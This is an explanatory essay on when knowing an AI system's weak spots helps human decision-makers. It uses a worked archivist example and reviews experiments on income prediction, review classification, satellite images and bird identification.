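# Why knowing where an AI errs does not help when humans are also weak there

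## What it is worth to know where an AI errs

When AI systems read documents, sort images, answer questions or recommend decisions, people decide whether to accept the output. A system that is right nineteen times in twenty on ordinary cases may do little better than chance on some recognisable kind of case. Users can often learn which kind from a warning, from training or from experience. Much research on human–AI interaction examines whether a person with an AI's help can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call this result complementarity and observe that it is hard to produce in experiments. One reason is that knowing where an AI errs improves the result only when the user has a better way to handle those cases.

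Suppose an archivist, Ruth, uses an AI system to transcribe parish registers. She correctly notices that it often misreads water-damaged pages, so she spends an afternoon transcribing those pages herself. But the faint ink is as hard for her to read as it was for the AI, and she makes at least as many mistakes, so the register is no more accurate.

The damaged pages are the AI's *failure region*, a describable group of cases in which an AI is much less accurate than it is overall. Ruth has *error knowledge*, a correct belief about which cases lie in that region. But she may lack a good *fallback*, which is whatever a user can do instead of accepting the AI's answer. One fallback is to answer alone. Ruth could also leave the entry blank. This is *abstention*, giving no answer on a case and accepting the consequences of leaving it undecided. She could send the page to a specialist in old handwriting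 or pay for an ultraviolet photograph. Both are forms of *escalation*, passing a case to a more skilled person or a further test, which takes extra time or money. Or she could get a *second opinion*, a further judgement on the same case from another person or another AI.

*Reliance* means how often a user adopts the AI's answer, which can differ for good reason from how much the user says they trust it. Ruth may truthfully say that she distrusts the AI on damaged pages and still adopt its readings there, because she has nothing better.

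### The value of information

In decision theory, information has value to a decision-maker only if it may change which available action is best. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the theorem behind this rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in a 1967 note. If two people face the same choice, one might act now while the other first sees the result of a free experiment. The person who acts now must pick a single act whatever the experiment would have shown, while the person who waits can pick the best act for each result. Waiting cannot do worse on average, since the person who waits could still pick the same act whatever the result. It does strictly better if some possible result would change the choice, but the experiment has no value if every result leads to the same act.

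Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson each had a version of this idea before Good. Skyrms found Ramsey's in two unpublished manuscript pages from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to Hosiasson's in a neglected paper from 1931.

For a failure region R, the rule becomes:

value of error knowledge = P(R) × (expected payoff of the best available action in R − expected payoff in R of what the user would have done without the knowledge)

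P(R) is the share of all cases that lie in R. The value is never negative, because carrying on as before is always an available action.

Suppose Ruth's register has 1,000 entries, 200 of them on damaged pages. The AI reads 95% of the clean entries and 55% of the damaged ones correctly, so it gets 760 plus 110, or 870, right. If Ruth takes over the damaged pages and reads them with 50% accuracy, she gets 100 right instead of 110, and the total drops to 860. If her colleague Martin takes them over and reads them with 70% accuracy, he gets 140 right, and the total rises to 900. For Martin the formula gives 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.55) = 0.03, or 30 more correct entries in a thousand. Ruth would lose 10 entries by taking over, so she does better to keep the AI's readings. Knowing where the AI errs is therefore worth nothing to her as long as those are her only two options.

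Inside R, a fallback has to beat the AI's accuracy of 55%. Neither the AI's overall accuracy of 87% nor the fact that 55% is a poor score should affect whether to use the fallback. A machine being bad at something does not imply that a person would be better at it, though people are likely to assume so.

What the user would otherwise have done matters just as much. Suppose Martin had never used the AI and was transcribing every entry himself at 70% accuracy, getting 700 right. Once he learns that the AI's errors cluster on damaged pages, he might give it the 800 clean entries and keep the rest, and he too would reach 900. All of his gain would come from the clean pages, because the knowledge changed what he did only on those pages. The formula then needs a second term of the same form for the cases outside R.

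Skyrms spells out the assumptions behind Good's theorem. The experiment must cost nothing, and it must leave the facts unchanged. Lighting a match to check that it is dry fails the second condition, because it uses up the match. The decision-maker must also use the result correctly, which Ruth does not do when she takes over the damaged pages. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this last problem in its model of AI assistance. In the model, the effect of assistance is the value that the AI's information would add to the person's own if the person used it ideally, minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty exceeds that value, sound information leaves people worse off. The same subtraction applies to knowing where an AI errs. The formula gives the most that a user could gain from that knowledge, and a user who overreacts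 to it can end up with a loss.

### Leaving a case open or passing it on

Ruth reads damaged pages no better than the AI, but she has other options. To compare them, we can count each wrong entry as a loss of 1 and each right one as 0. Accepting the AI's reading of a damaged entry then has an average loss of 0.45, the chance that it is wrong.

| What Ruth does with a damaged entry | Expected cost | Beats the AI's reading when |
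|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's reading | 0.45 | |
| Read it herself (50% right) | 0.50 | never |
| Give it to Martin (70% right) | 0.30, plus his time | his time costs less than 0.15 |
| Leave it blank | the cost of a blank | a blank costs less than 0.45 |
| Refer it to an expert (85% right) | 0.15, plus the referral | the referral costs less than 0.30 |

If the penalty for a blank is 0.20 units, leaving all 200 damaged entries blank loses 40 units, whereas the AI's errors would have lost 90. Knowing where the AI errs is now worth 50 units to Ruth, even though she reads no better than before.

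The threshold of 0.45 is an instance of the reject rule that C. K. Chow worked out for character-recognition machines and gave its standard form in 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970) restated the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Under this rule, the machine should decline to answer whenever the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the relative losses from an error and a rejection. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the machine declines when its chance of error exceeds c. At c = 0.20, it answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The AI meets that standard on clean pages but not on damaged ones.

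*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure of 0.20 to show how little a user needs to know. Once a probability is above 0.80, whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96 does not affect the decision. By the value-of-information rule, an audit that moved Ruth's estimate for clean pages from 95% to 97% would be worth nothing to her, because it would not change what she does with them.

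The same logic applies to escalation, except that the expert's error also counts. An expert who is 85% accurate on damaged pages still errs on 15% of them, so a referral removes 0.30 of expected error and is worth making if it costs less than that. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a case should go to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. Without the expert's loss, this becomes the rule for plain rejection. They add that deferral helps only to the extent that the expert handles the case better than the model would have.

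That comparison can go out of date. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), the optimal rule uses the expert's chance of being right at the moment of asking, which may have changed since last month. If the handwriting specialist slipped from 85% to 60% on these pages, a referral would be worth at most 0.05 to Ruth. Small misjudgements do little harm. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the loss from sending a case to the wrong judge is proportional to the gap between the two judges' chances of error. The gap between Ruth and the AI is 0.05 per damaged entry, so taking 200 of them over from the AI led to only 10 more errors.

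The table includes Martin's time because its cost can cancel out his advantage. If an hour of his work on a damaged page costs the archive as much as the errors it prevents would have, the register improves but the archive gains nothing overall. Ferrario and colleagues complain that research on complementarity generally leaves out both the size of the gain and the cost of the interaction that produced it.

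### When a weak user can still gain

When a task has only two possible answers, knowing that an AI is usually wrong can help even someone who can't do the task. Suppose the system only had to say whether each entry records a baptism or a burial, and on damaged pages it was right 40% of the time. Ruth could write down the opposite answer every time and be right on 60%, without deciphering a word. If the system were right 55% of the time, reversing its answers would make her right only 45% of the time. In a two-answer task, an AI is hardest to use when it is right about half the time.

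The trick also works only when there are two possible answers. If the AI has to pick one of four surnames and is right 40% of the time, its choice is probably wrong, but Ruth still doesn't know which of the other three is right. If she picks one of them at random, she will be right 20% of the time, half as often as if she had kept the AI's choice.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that when there are two possible answers and an error carries a penalty of 1, abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is below 0.5, because a random guess carries an average penalty of 0.5.

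The user's average accuracy can also mislead. Ruth gets half of the 200 damaged entries right overall, but she grew up in the parish and recognises the family in 60 of them. She gets 54 of those 60 right, and only 46 of the other 140. If the AI is 55% accurate on both groups, she should take over the 60 and leave the 140 to the AI. Together they then get 54 plus 77, or 131, of the damaged entries right, which brings the total for the whole register to 891. Going by her overall average, she would have left all 200 to the AI, which would get 110 right.

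For this to work, Ruth must be able to tell which entries are the 60. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a similar rule, which used the human answer only when the human's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. How well such a rule works depends on how closely confidence tracks correctness, and the link may be weak. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had groups of three people answer the same questions and found that closer agreement within a group went only weakly with right answers. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had drawn more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.64, where 0.5 would mean that agreement carried no information. Agreement within a group differs from one person's sense of what she can read, so the figure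 does not transfer directly to Ruth, but it is a reason to expect her to gain fewer than the full 21 extra entries.

So far every choice has been all or nothing, either accepting the reading or doing something else. But many decisions are a matter of degree, and in those even a little doubt can shift the best action slightly. In his version of the theorem, Ramsey showed that when a decision-maker sets a quantity on a continuous scale, any evidence bearing on the uncertain fact has positive value.

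Suppose the archive publishes each transcription with a probability that it is correct, and scores itself by the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the transcription is correct, 0 if it is not). If Ruth doesn't know where the AI errs, she can only assign 87% to every entry, and the average penalty is about 0.113. If she does know, she assigns 95% to clean entries and 55% to damaged ones, which cuts the penalty by more than a fifth, to about 0.088, without making any more entries correct. Amin and colleagues show that under a squared penalty the value of a signal equals the variance it removes, which here is 0.0256. The benefit goes to those who use the register afterwards. A genealogist who sees 55% beside a surname can look for a second document before building a family tree on it, and someone whose money depends on the answer can risk less.

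### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Ruth reads clean pages with 75% accuracy and damaged ones with 50%, while Martin reads both with 70%. Working alone, each gets 700 of the 1,000 entries right, 17 percentage points below the AI. Despite having the same average accuracy as Ruth, Martin can add 30 right entries to the AI's total by taking over the damaged pages, whereas Ruth would lose 10 if she took over all of them.

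Counts of each combination of right and wrong answers from the human and the AI show the difference. The counts below are consistent with everything said about the two archivists so far, assuming Martin's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Of 1,000 entries | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right | 660 | 40 |
| Ruth wrong | 210 | 90 |
| Martin right | 609 | 91 |
| Martin wrong | 261 | 39 |

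The *correctable share* is the share of all cases in which the AI is wrong and the human, working alone, is right. It is 4.0% for Ruth and 9.1% for Martin. The *both-wrong share* is the share of all cases in which both are wrong, so choosing between their answers cannot help. It is 9.0% for Ruth and 3.9% for Martin. The *oracle ceiling* is the accuracy reached by choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or the human has it. It equals the AI's accuracy plus the correctable share, and is 91.0% with Ruth and 96.1% with Martin.

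If two judges err on 130 and 300 entries and their mistakes are unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 39. Martin and the AI are both wrong on about that many, but Ruth and the AI are both wrong on 90. Ruth and the AI therefore have *correlated errors*, meaning errors that fall on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This can happen when the only legible stroke in a surname is a capital T and both Ruth and the AI guess Taylor. If she then takes the AI's agreement as confirmation, she has counted the same stroke twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. In their model, this mistake can make a person with AI advice less accurate than the same person without it.

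Shi and colleagues generalize this arithmetic. They call the correctable share the "opportunity" and the share of cases in which the AI is right and the human is wrong the "risk". For two judges of given accuracy, the more their errors overlap, the smaller both shares become, and the less anyone can gain by choosing between them. Even a perfect choice can improve on the better judge by no more than the smaller of the two shares. Ruth's 4.0% is therefore the most that any warning, training course or interface can add if it ends with her picking either her own reading or the AI's. To gain more, she needs an answer that neither of them had. An expert or a further test might supply one, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that people who exchange information with an AI sometimes arrive at an answer that neither side proposed at first. The share of cases that both get wrong can be much larger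 than Ruth's. It was about 22% on the mixed set of hard questions that Xu and colleagues used.

The ceiling can't serve as a method for making decisions, because filling in the table requires the true answers. As Ferrario and colleagues observe, anyone who had those when deciding would have no use for the AI. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports such a ceiling for a comparison of AI models with senior experts, and adds that the figure does not specify a routing rule anyone could implement. *Routing* means using a rule to decide, case by case, whose answer to use. Its accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases where the rule replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, minus the share where it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong human one.

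"Martin reads the damaged pages" is a crude routing rule. On those pages he corrects 63 of the AI's 90 errors and spoils 33 of its 110 right readings, for a net gain of 30. If Ruth reads them instead, she corrects 30 errors and spoils 40 right readings. With Martin, 900 entries are right out of a possible 961. The missing 61 are the 33 right readings he spoiled and 28 errors on clean pages that he would have caught had he looked. Knowing that the AI is weak on damaged pages does not help him find any of these 61.

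## Predicting incomes with an AI that states its confidence

Ruth had to notice for herself that the AI misread damaged pages. Many AI systems attach a *confidence score* to each answer, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If the scores are accurate, a low score marks a case the AI is likely to get wrong, and users don't have to work out what such cases have in common. They could follow the AI when the score is high and decide alone when it is low. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people do this and whether it helps. People relied on the AI more when its score was higher, but the scores did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers attributed this to people and the AI making errors on much the same cases.

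### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, including age, sex, marital status, occupation and years of education. Each fact was shown with how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. Few online workers know much about incomes in 1994, so the researchers provided these numbers and 20 practice trials to bring them closer to the level of the AI, a statistical model trained on the same census data.

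In each of 40 test trials, the worker answered first, then saw some information from the AI, and then chose either their own answer or the AI's. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. Three features of the task varied:

- Half of the workers saw the AI's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.
- Half saw the AI's prediction. The other half had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
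- Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, and they knew this.

The combinations made eight conditions, with nine workers in each.

A random sample would have contained few cases on which the AI was unsure, so the researchers divided the range of confidence from 50% to 100% into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each band for every worker. The AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that when its confidence was 70%, for example, it was right about 70% of the time. Its accuracy should therefore have been about 55% in the lowest band and 95% in the highest, with an average of 75% across all five. It did score 75%, compared with 84% on a representative sample. The workers alone scored 65%.

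### More selective reliance, no better decisions

The main measure of reliance was how often workers who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer or, when its prediction was hidden, how often workers handed the case over. Workers who saw no confidence score switched about equally often in all five confidence bands. Those who saw one switched much more often when it was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The effect of showing confidence depended on the confidence level (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). The pattern held even among workers who had to hand cases over without seeing the AI's prediction.

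Final accuracy did not detectably change. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list the assisted workers' accuracy as 73%, two points below the AI alone. Workers also earned an average bonus of $1.16, less than the $1.30 they could have expected from taking the AI's answer in all 40 test trials.

In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The chart did not even make them more selective about when they relied on the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the charts looked equally sensible whether the model's confidence was high or low, since being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income in both cases.

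### Error boundaries

According to the paper, where the AI was sure, the workers were more willing to switch to its answer but had usually reached the same one already; where it was unsure, they relied on their own judgement, which was no better. A graph in the paper shows that the workers were less accurate than the AI in all five confidence bands, though the gap was smaller where confidence was low. On average, then, taking the AI's answer was the best choice in every band, and by the value-of-information rule, a score that never changes the best choice has no value. Reversing the AI's answer could not help either, because in a two-answer task the score belongs to the more likely answer and so never falls below 50%.

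Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of *error boundaries*. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, define an error boundary as the line between the cases a decision-maker gets right and those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the workers' and the AI's error boundaries were largely aligned in their task. The confidence scores helped workers see where the AI's boundary lay, but that would have been useful only if the workers' own boundary were different.

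The design made it likely that the workers and the model would struggle with the same cases. Both used the same eight facts, and the numbers beside those facts came from the model's training data. Some executives aged 50 with a 40-hour week earn more than $50,000 and some do not, and the table may not show which group a given person belongs to. If the model is 55% confident and has used nearly all the information in the eight facts, nobody reading the same table will do much better. These cases would be hard because the necessary information is missing, whether or not people and models share any blind spot. In other work, people can outperform an unsure AI, as some fact-checkers have.

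Marital status was meant to give some workers an advantage of this kind. It was the most important of the eight facts, the model in their condition lacked it, and the screen labelled it as extra information for them. But the model was 83% accurate without it on a representative sample, against 84% with it, presumably because other facts, such as age and sex, already provided most of the same information. This suggests that workers could use marital status to correct only about one case in a hundred, and only if they knew when it should outweigh the other facts. Workers did not rely on the incomplete model any less than on the full one.

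Drawing attention to such a fact may not be enough, even when the fact is informative. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes prompts that asked people to reflect on information their AI lacked. The prompts changed how people combined that information with the AI's output, but the effects on accuracy were more complicated than the researchers expected.

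### How well the evidence supports the explanation

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that showing the AI's confidence would improve accuracy. Only after it didn't did they propose that people and the AI had aligned error boundaries, meaning they tended to err on the same cases, so the experiment did not test this explanation.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest gain. Chance alone makes a worker's score over 40 such trials vary by six or seven percentage points, so the difference between the 36 workers who saw the AI's confidence and the 36 who did not has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A true gain of two points would usually have gone undetected. Some gain was also likely. The AI was ten points more accurate than the workers on average and had a smaller lead where it was unsure, so its lead must have exceeded ten points in at least one of the higher confidence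 bands. In any such band, the worker and the AI disagreed on more than a tenth of cases and the AI was usually right when they did, so switching to the AI's answer more often there should have helped a little.

The overlap is inferred from accuracy in each band, which is compatible with very different numbers of shared errors. Suppose the AI is right on 55 of 100 cases in the lowest band and a worker on 53. They could both be wrong on as many as 45 of the cases or on none. If their mistakes within the band are unrelated, the worker is right on about 24 of the AI's 45 errors but wrong on about 26 of its 55 right answers, so the worker would lose two correct answers by deciding all 100 cases alone. The figures for each band show that deciding alone whenever the AI is unsure could not have raised accuracy on average, but not that people failed on the same cases as the AI. The workers may have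 been right on many of the cases the AI got wrong, with no way to tell which ones.

### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, used the same census data, with five facts about each person, but also tried to estimate how likely the human was to be right. In a small study, they first found that participants' own confidence was not reliably related to their accuracy. So they estimated each participant's chance of being right from that participant's earlier decisions.

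Each participant judged 20 cases, and a program turned the answers into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar people in the training data, whose incomes were known, and applied the participant's rules to them. It estimated the participant's chance of being right as the proportion of correct predictions, giving closer matches more weight, and then compared this estimate with the AI's confidence.

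The main experiment had 289 valid participants and 20 test cases. Unassisted people were right on 72.1% of cases and the AI on 70%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 72.0%, no better than unassisted people. Three other groups used screens based on estimates of both the person's and the AI's chances of being right. The first screen showed both estimates. When the person was estimated to be likelier to be right, the second made them answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the third withheld the recommendation. These groups scored between 75.4% and 76.7%. Ma and colleagues put the improvement at about 3–4%, which is less than one extra right answer per person. Only the screen that sometimes made people answer first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = .027).

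Ma and colleagues explain the small gain much as Zhang and colleagues did, by saying that there were few cases which only one side could get right. Their figures allow a rough check. When the AI was right, unassisted people were right about 80% of the time. For people to reach 72.1% overall, they must also have been right on about 54% of the AI's errors. Out of 100 cases, that gives:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
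|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 14 |

People and the AI were both wrong on about 14 cases in 100. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 8, so the errors were correlated. But on 30 cases in 100, only one of them was right. Always choosing the correct answer in those cases would have raised accuracy to about 86% (the oracle ceiling), 14 points above people alone. The overlap in errors therefore cannot explain why the gain was only four points.

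Much of the shortfall came from choosing wrongly between the person's answer and the AI's. In a preliminary test with 30 people, the method chose correctly in 76.4% of the cases where only one of the two was right, compared with 66.7% for a rule based on the AI's confidence alone. Participants in the main experiment would have scored about 79% if they had always followed the method, but a quarter of those who saw both figures said they had ignored them. These calculations combine results from different groups of participants, so they are approximate, but they suggest that choosing better between the same people and the same AI could have produced a larger gain than the experiment did.

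### A task in which people could correct the AI

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In one task, roughly 100 people per condition judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence outperformed both the AI and people working alone.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
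| Incomes, Zhang and colleagues | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Incomes, Ma and colleagues (best version) | 72% | 70% | 77% |
| Beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues | 82% | 84% | 89% |

Ma and colleagues point to a difference in how much human and AI errors overlapped. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, unassisted people were more accurate on cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right. If that holds for the beer reviews, people could correct more than 82% of the AI's errors, and both were wrong on less than 3% of the reviews, compared with about 14% of cases in the income task studied by Ma and colleagues.

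The material probably explains part of the difference. A beer review normally contains the evidence needed to classify it, and Bansal and colleagues kept only unambiguous ones, so an ordinary reader may easily understand a review that an AI misreads. A table of facts about a person can leave their income uncertain however carefully someone reads it.

A good partnership requires people and the AI to correct each other's mistakes. On book reviews, the same kind of assistance raised accuracy by only 2.2% relative to unassisted people. Bansal and colleagues blame a stronger correlation between human and AI errors, yet they also report that most people correctly judged most of the reviews the AI got wrong. That finding fits poorly with their explanation and suggests instead that there were too few reviews that people misjudged and the AI could have corrected.

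### Changing where the AI errs

The income and review studies differ in their tasks, participants and payments, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of overlap. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) varied overlap directly in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They first had 305 people judge ages from photographs, predict whether defendants would reoffend, and predict whether speed daters would want a second date. They then built equally accurate artificial advisers that erred either where people usually erred, where people were usually right, or at random. Another 596 people each worked with one of these advisers.

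People followed 43% of the advice that contradicted them when the adviser erred as people do, but only 26% when it erred where people were usually right. The second kind of adviser still changed more decisions overall because it contradicted people far more often. It also raised accuracy slightly more, though it fell further short of what it could have achieved. In the paper's regression estimates, people accepted about 36% of its correct opposing advice and 12% of its wrong advice, compared with 47% and 34% for the adviser with human-like errors. Its mistakes were easier to reject because they fell on cases that people found easy, which may explain why it raised accuracy more. The accuracy analysis was exploratory, so it supports the overlap explanation but does not establish the size of the effect.

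*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the loss of reliance, in which, when an AI contradicts people where they feel sure, they also rely on it less where they need help. The paper proposes switching between an AI model that matches people's judgement and one trained on the cases where people are unsure. Switching improved accuracy in simulations, some of which used real data on human accuracy and confidence.

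In this literature, alignment can also mean how well an AI's confidence values fit people's confidence in their own predictions, which is easy to confuse with overlapping errors. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses the term this way and reports that, in a card-game experiment with 703 people, closer alignment went with more useful assistance.

Changing how much a real language model's errors overlap with human errors may be difficult. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts meant to change this overlap, such as asking the model to correct for likely human errors or to argue against its first line of reasoning. The correlation between human and AI errors turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

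In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Bennouna (2026) paired the same people with two language models and estimated how much they would gain by trusting each one appropriately. The gain was about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so learning how far to trust an AI helps more when the AI has more to add.

Inkpen and colleagues varied the type of error the AI made while keeping its accuracy at 75%. Their 58 participants watched videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. Working alone, they recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. One version of the AI caught 95% of stalls but raised many false alarms, another rarely raised a false alarm but missed many stalls, and a third erred equally in both directions.

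Across all participants, the version of the AI made no significant difference (p = .55). Among those of middling skill, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the AI that was strong on stalls. The other two versions produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. The middling group had only eight people, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Few participants seem to have needed to know what errors the AI made to benefit from it. After 80 videos with the AI, 72% of those surveyed disagreed or were unsure that they knew what kinds of error it made, and most thought it erred equally on flowing and stalled vessels, whichever version they had used.

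## Telling people an AI's weak spots in reviews, satellite images and birds

In the blood-vessel experiment, most participants never worked out what kinds of error their AI made. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told participants what kinds of error the AI made. They used the same design for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images and naming birds. People are poor at the reviews and good at the satellite images, so the experiment gives some idea of how much a warning's value depends on the reader's ability.

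### The design

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each combination of task and condition. They later excluded 16 who failed an attention check or had extremely low scores. Each participant labelled 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and others saw the AI's answer plus, on ten of the items, a sentence about how the AI performed on items of that type. The paper calls these sentences *behavior descriptions*, but in this experiment they were all warnings.

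The researchers simulated the AI and fixed its answers so that every participant saw the same number of errors: one among 20 ordinary items, three among five items of one weak type, and four among five of another.

| Task | Possible answers | AI right on 40% of | AI right on 20% of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Genuine or fake | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
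| Satellite images | Ten kinds of scene | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Ten species | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

For reviews, the warning gave the AI's accuracy, as in "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". For satellite images and birds, it gave how often the AI confused two classes, from which readers could also infer the likely right answer.

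### Satellite images: a warning people did not need

People working alone labelled about 90% of the satellite images correctly, compared with the AI's 73% over the 30 items. Neither the AI nor the warnings detectably changed overall accuracy (p = .534). Both groups with the AI scored about five percentage points higher than unaided people on the ordinary images, where the AI was 95% accurate. The three groups did not differ significantly on clouds, glaciers, meadows and golf courses.

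Cabrera and colleagues think that people were good enough at this task to catch the AI's mistakes without prompting. People were already relying on their own eyesight, which worked very well here, so the warnings could change little. An exploratory analysis found that the warned group started out more accurate, so the warnings may have helped people discover the AI's faults sooner. By the end of the session, the warned group was about as accurate as people working alone.

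### Birds: undoing the harm done by the AI

The woodpeckers are the only type of item on which the paper reports that people using the AI did significantly better with warnings than without them. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. A red-headed woodpecker's whole head is red, while a red-bellied woodpecker has a barred back and red only on its crown or nape. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning did significantly worse than those with no AI, apparently because they accepted the wrong name the AI gave. The warnings brought accuracy back to about the level of people working alone.

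So the participants seem to have had good judgment of their own, which they set aside for the AI's answer until the warning prompted them to look again. But they could also have succeeded without looking. If the AI confuses two woodpeckers 80% of the time, someone who always writes down the other name will be right 80% of the time.

Results for one of the five woodpeckers could show whether participants recognised the birds or swapped names automatically. The AI named that bird correctly, so participants who recognised it would get it right, while those who swapped automatically would get it wrong. Recognition is the simpler explanation, since people without the AI did well. But the paper reports accuracy for all five woodpeckers together, so its figures don't rule out swapping.

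For the wrens, neither the AI nor the warnings had a significant effect. Perhaps lay people find wrens harder to tell apart. The AI was also wrong less often about them, so swapping names would have raised accuracy only from 40% to 60%, compared with 20% to 80% for the woodpeckers. Each person saw only five wrens, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

Across all 30 birds, people with the AI and the warnings scored about eight points higher than people working alone (p = .048) and outperformed the AI. They were not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings.

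### Reviews: weak readers and an even weaker AI

Hotel reviews are the natural place to look for users who are weak where the AI is weak. The collection contained 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by paid workers. Participants working alone were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) had found that unaided people were right 51.1% of the time on reviews from the same collection, while a simple statistical model was right 87% of the time. People have since done no better on a related task. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people asked to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models were right 50.8% of the time, and the language models tested were no more accurate.

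In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, participants who had the AI and the warnings scored about 14 points higher than people working alone, but the warnings produced no significant gain on short reviews or on those full of exclamation marks. A rough calculation from the paper's confidence intervals suggests that almost all of the improvement came from the 20 ordinary reviews rather than the ten that carried a warning. Fourteen points over 30 reviews is 4.2 extra right answers, and the warned group's advantage of about 20.5 points on the ordinary reviews accounts for about 4.1 of them.

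The AI was right on only three of those ten reviews, so readers could have expected to do better by guessing at random. This suggests that the warnings failed for some reason other than the readers being no better than the AI. The table shows what a participant could have scored, assuming that people working alone were right on 56% of every kind of review.

| Strategy | Right out of 30 | Accuracy |
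|---|---|---|
| Decide every review alone | 17 | 56% |
| Follow the AI throughout | 22 | 73% |
| Follow the AI, but decide alone when there is a warning | 25 | 82% |
| Follow the AI, but reverse its answer when there is a warning | 26 | 87% |
| Average of participants who saw the warnings | 21 | 70% |

A participant could have scored 87% without reading any reviews, by reversing the AI's answers on the ten reviews where it was weak, as Ruth could with baptisms and burials. So even participants who couldn't recognise a fake review could have benefited from the warnings.

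Human weakness may still explain part of the result. Without warnings, the AI raised people's accuracy on ordinary reviews by about 13.5 points, roughly a third of the gap between their own accuracy and the AI's. If the AI had swayed people equally on its weak reviews, their accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 47%. The warned group ended up close to 56%. The warnings may therefore have worked much as they did for the woodpeckers, by sending people back to their own judgement, which was poor in this task. About 22 people per condition judged five reviews of each weak type, so chance alone gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of about seven points, and a nine-point recovery could have gone undetected.

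Consistently reversing the AI's answers would have raised accuracy on the ten reviews to 70%, about 14 points above people working alone. The warned group's advantage there was only about one point, so most participants probably did not reverse the answers consistently. The average is not enough to tell what they did instead. The group would have scored about 56% if everyone had ignored the AI and decided alone, and almost the same if two-thirds had reversed every answer and the rest had followed the AI.

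### Why people might not reverse a bad answer

According to Cabrera and colleagues, the review warnings were probably not "actionable" enough, and people who knew that the AI was likely to be wrong still did not know whether to override it. This is a little surprising, because if "fake" is probably wrong, "genuine" is probably right. But people have to infer that themselves, whereas a warning that the AI confuses two woodpeckers gives them the likely alternative. The review and bird tasks therefore differ partly in how the warnings were worded, as well as in human ability. A warning such as "reviews like this are usually genuine when the AI calls them fake" would help to separate the effects of wording and ability. Cabrera and colleagues list suggesting alternative labels among the variations that future experiments could test.

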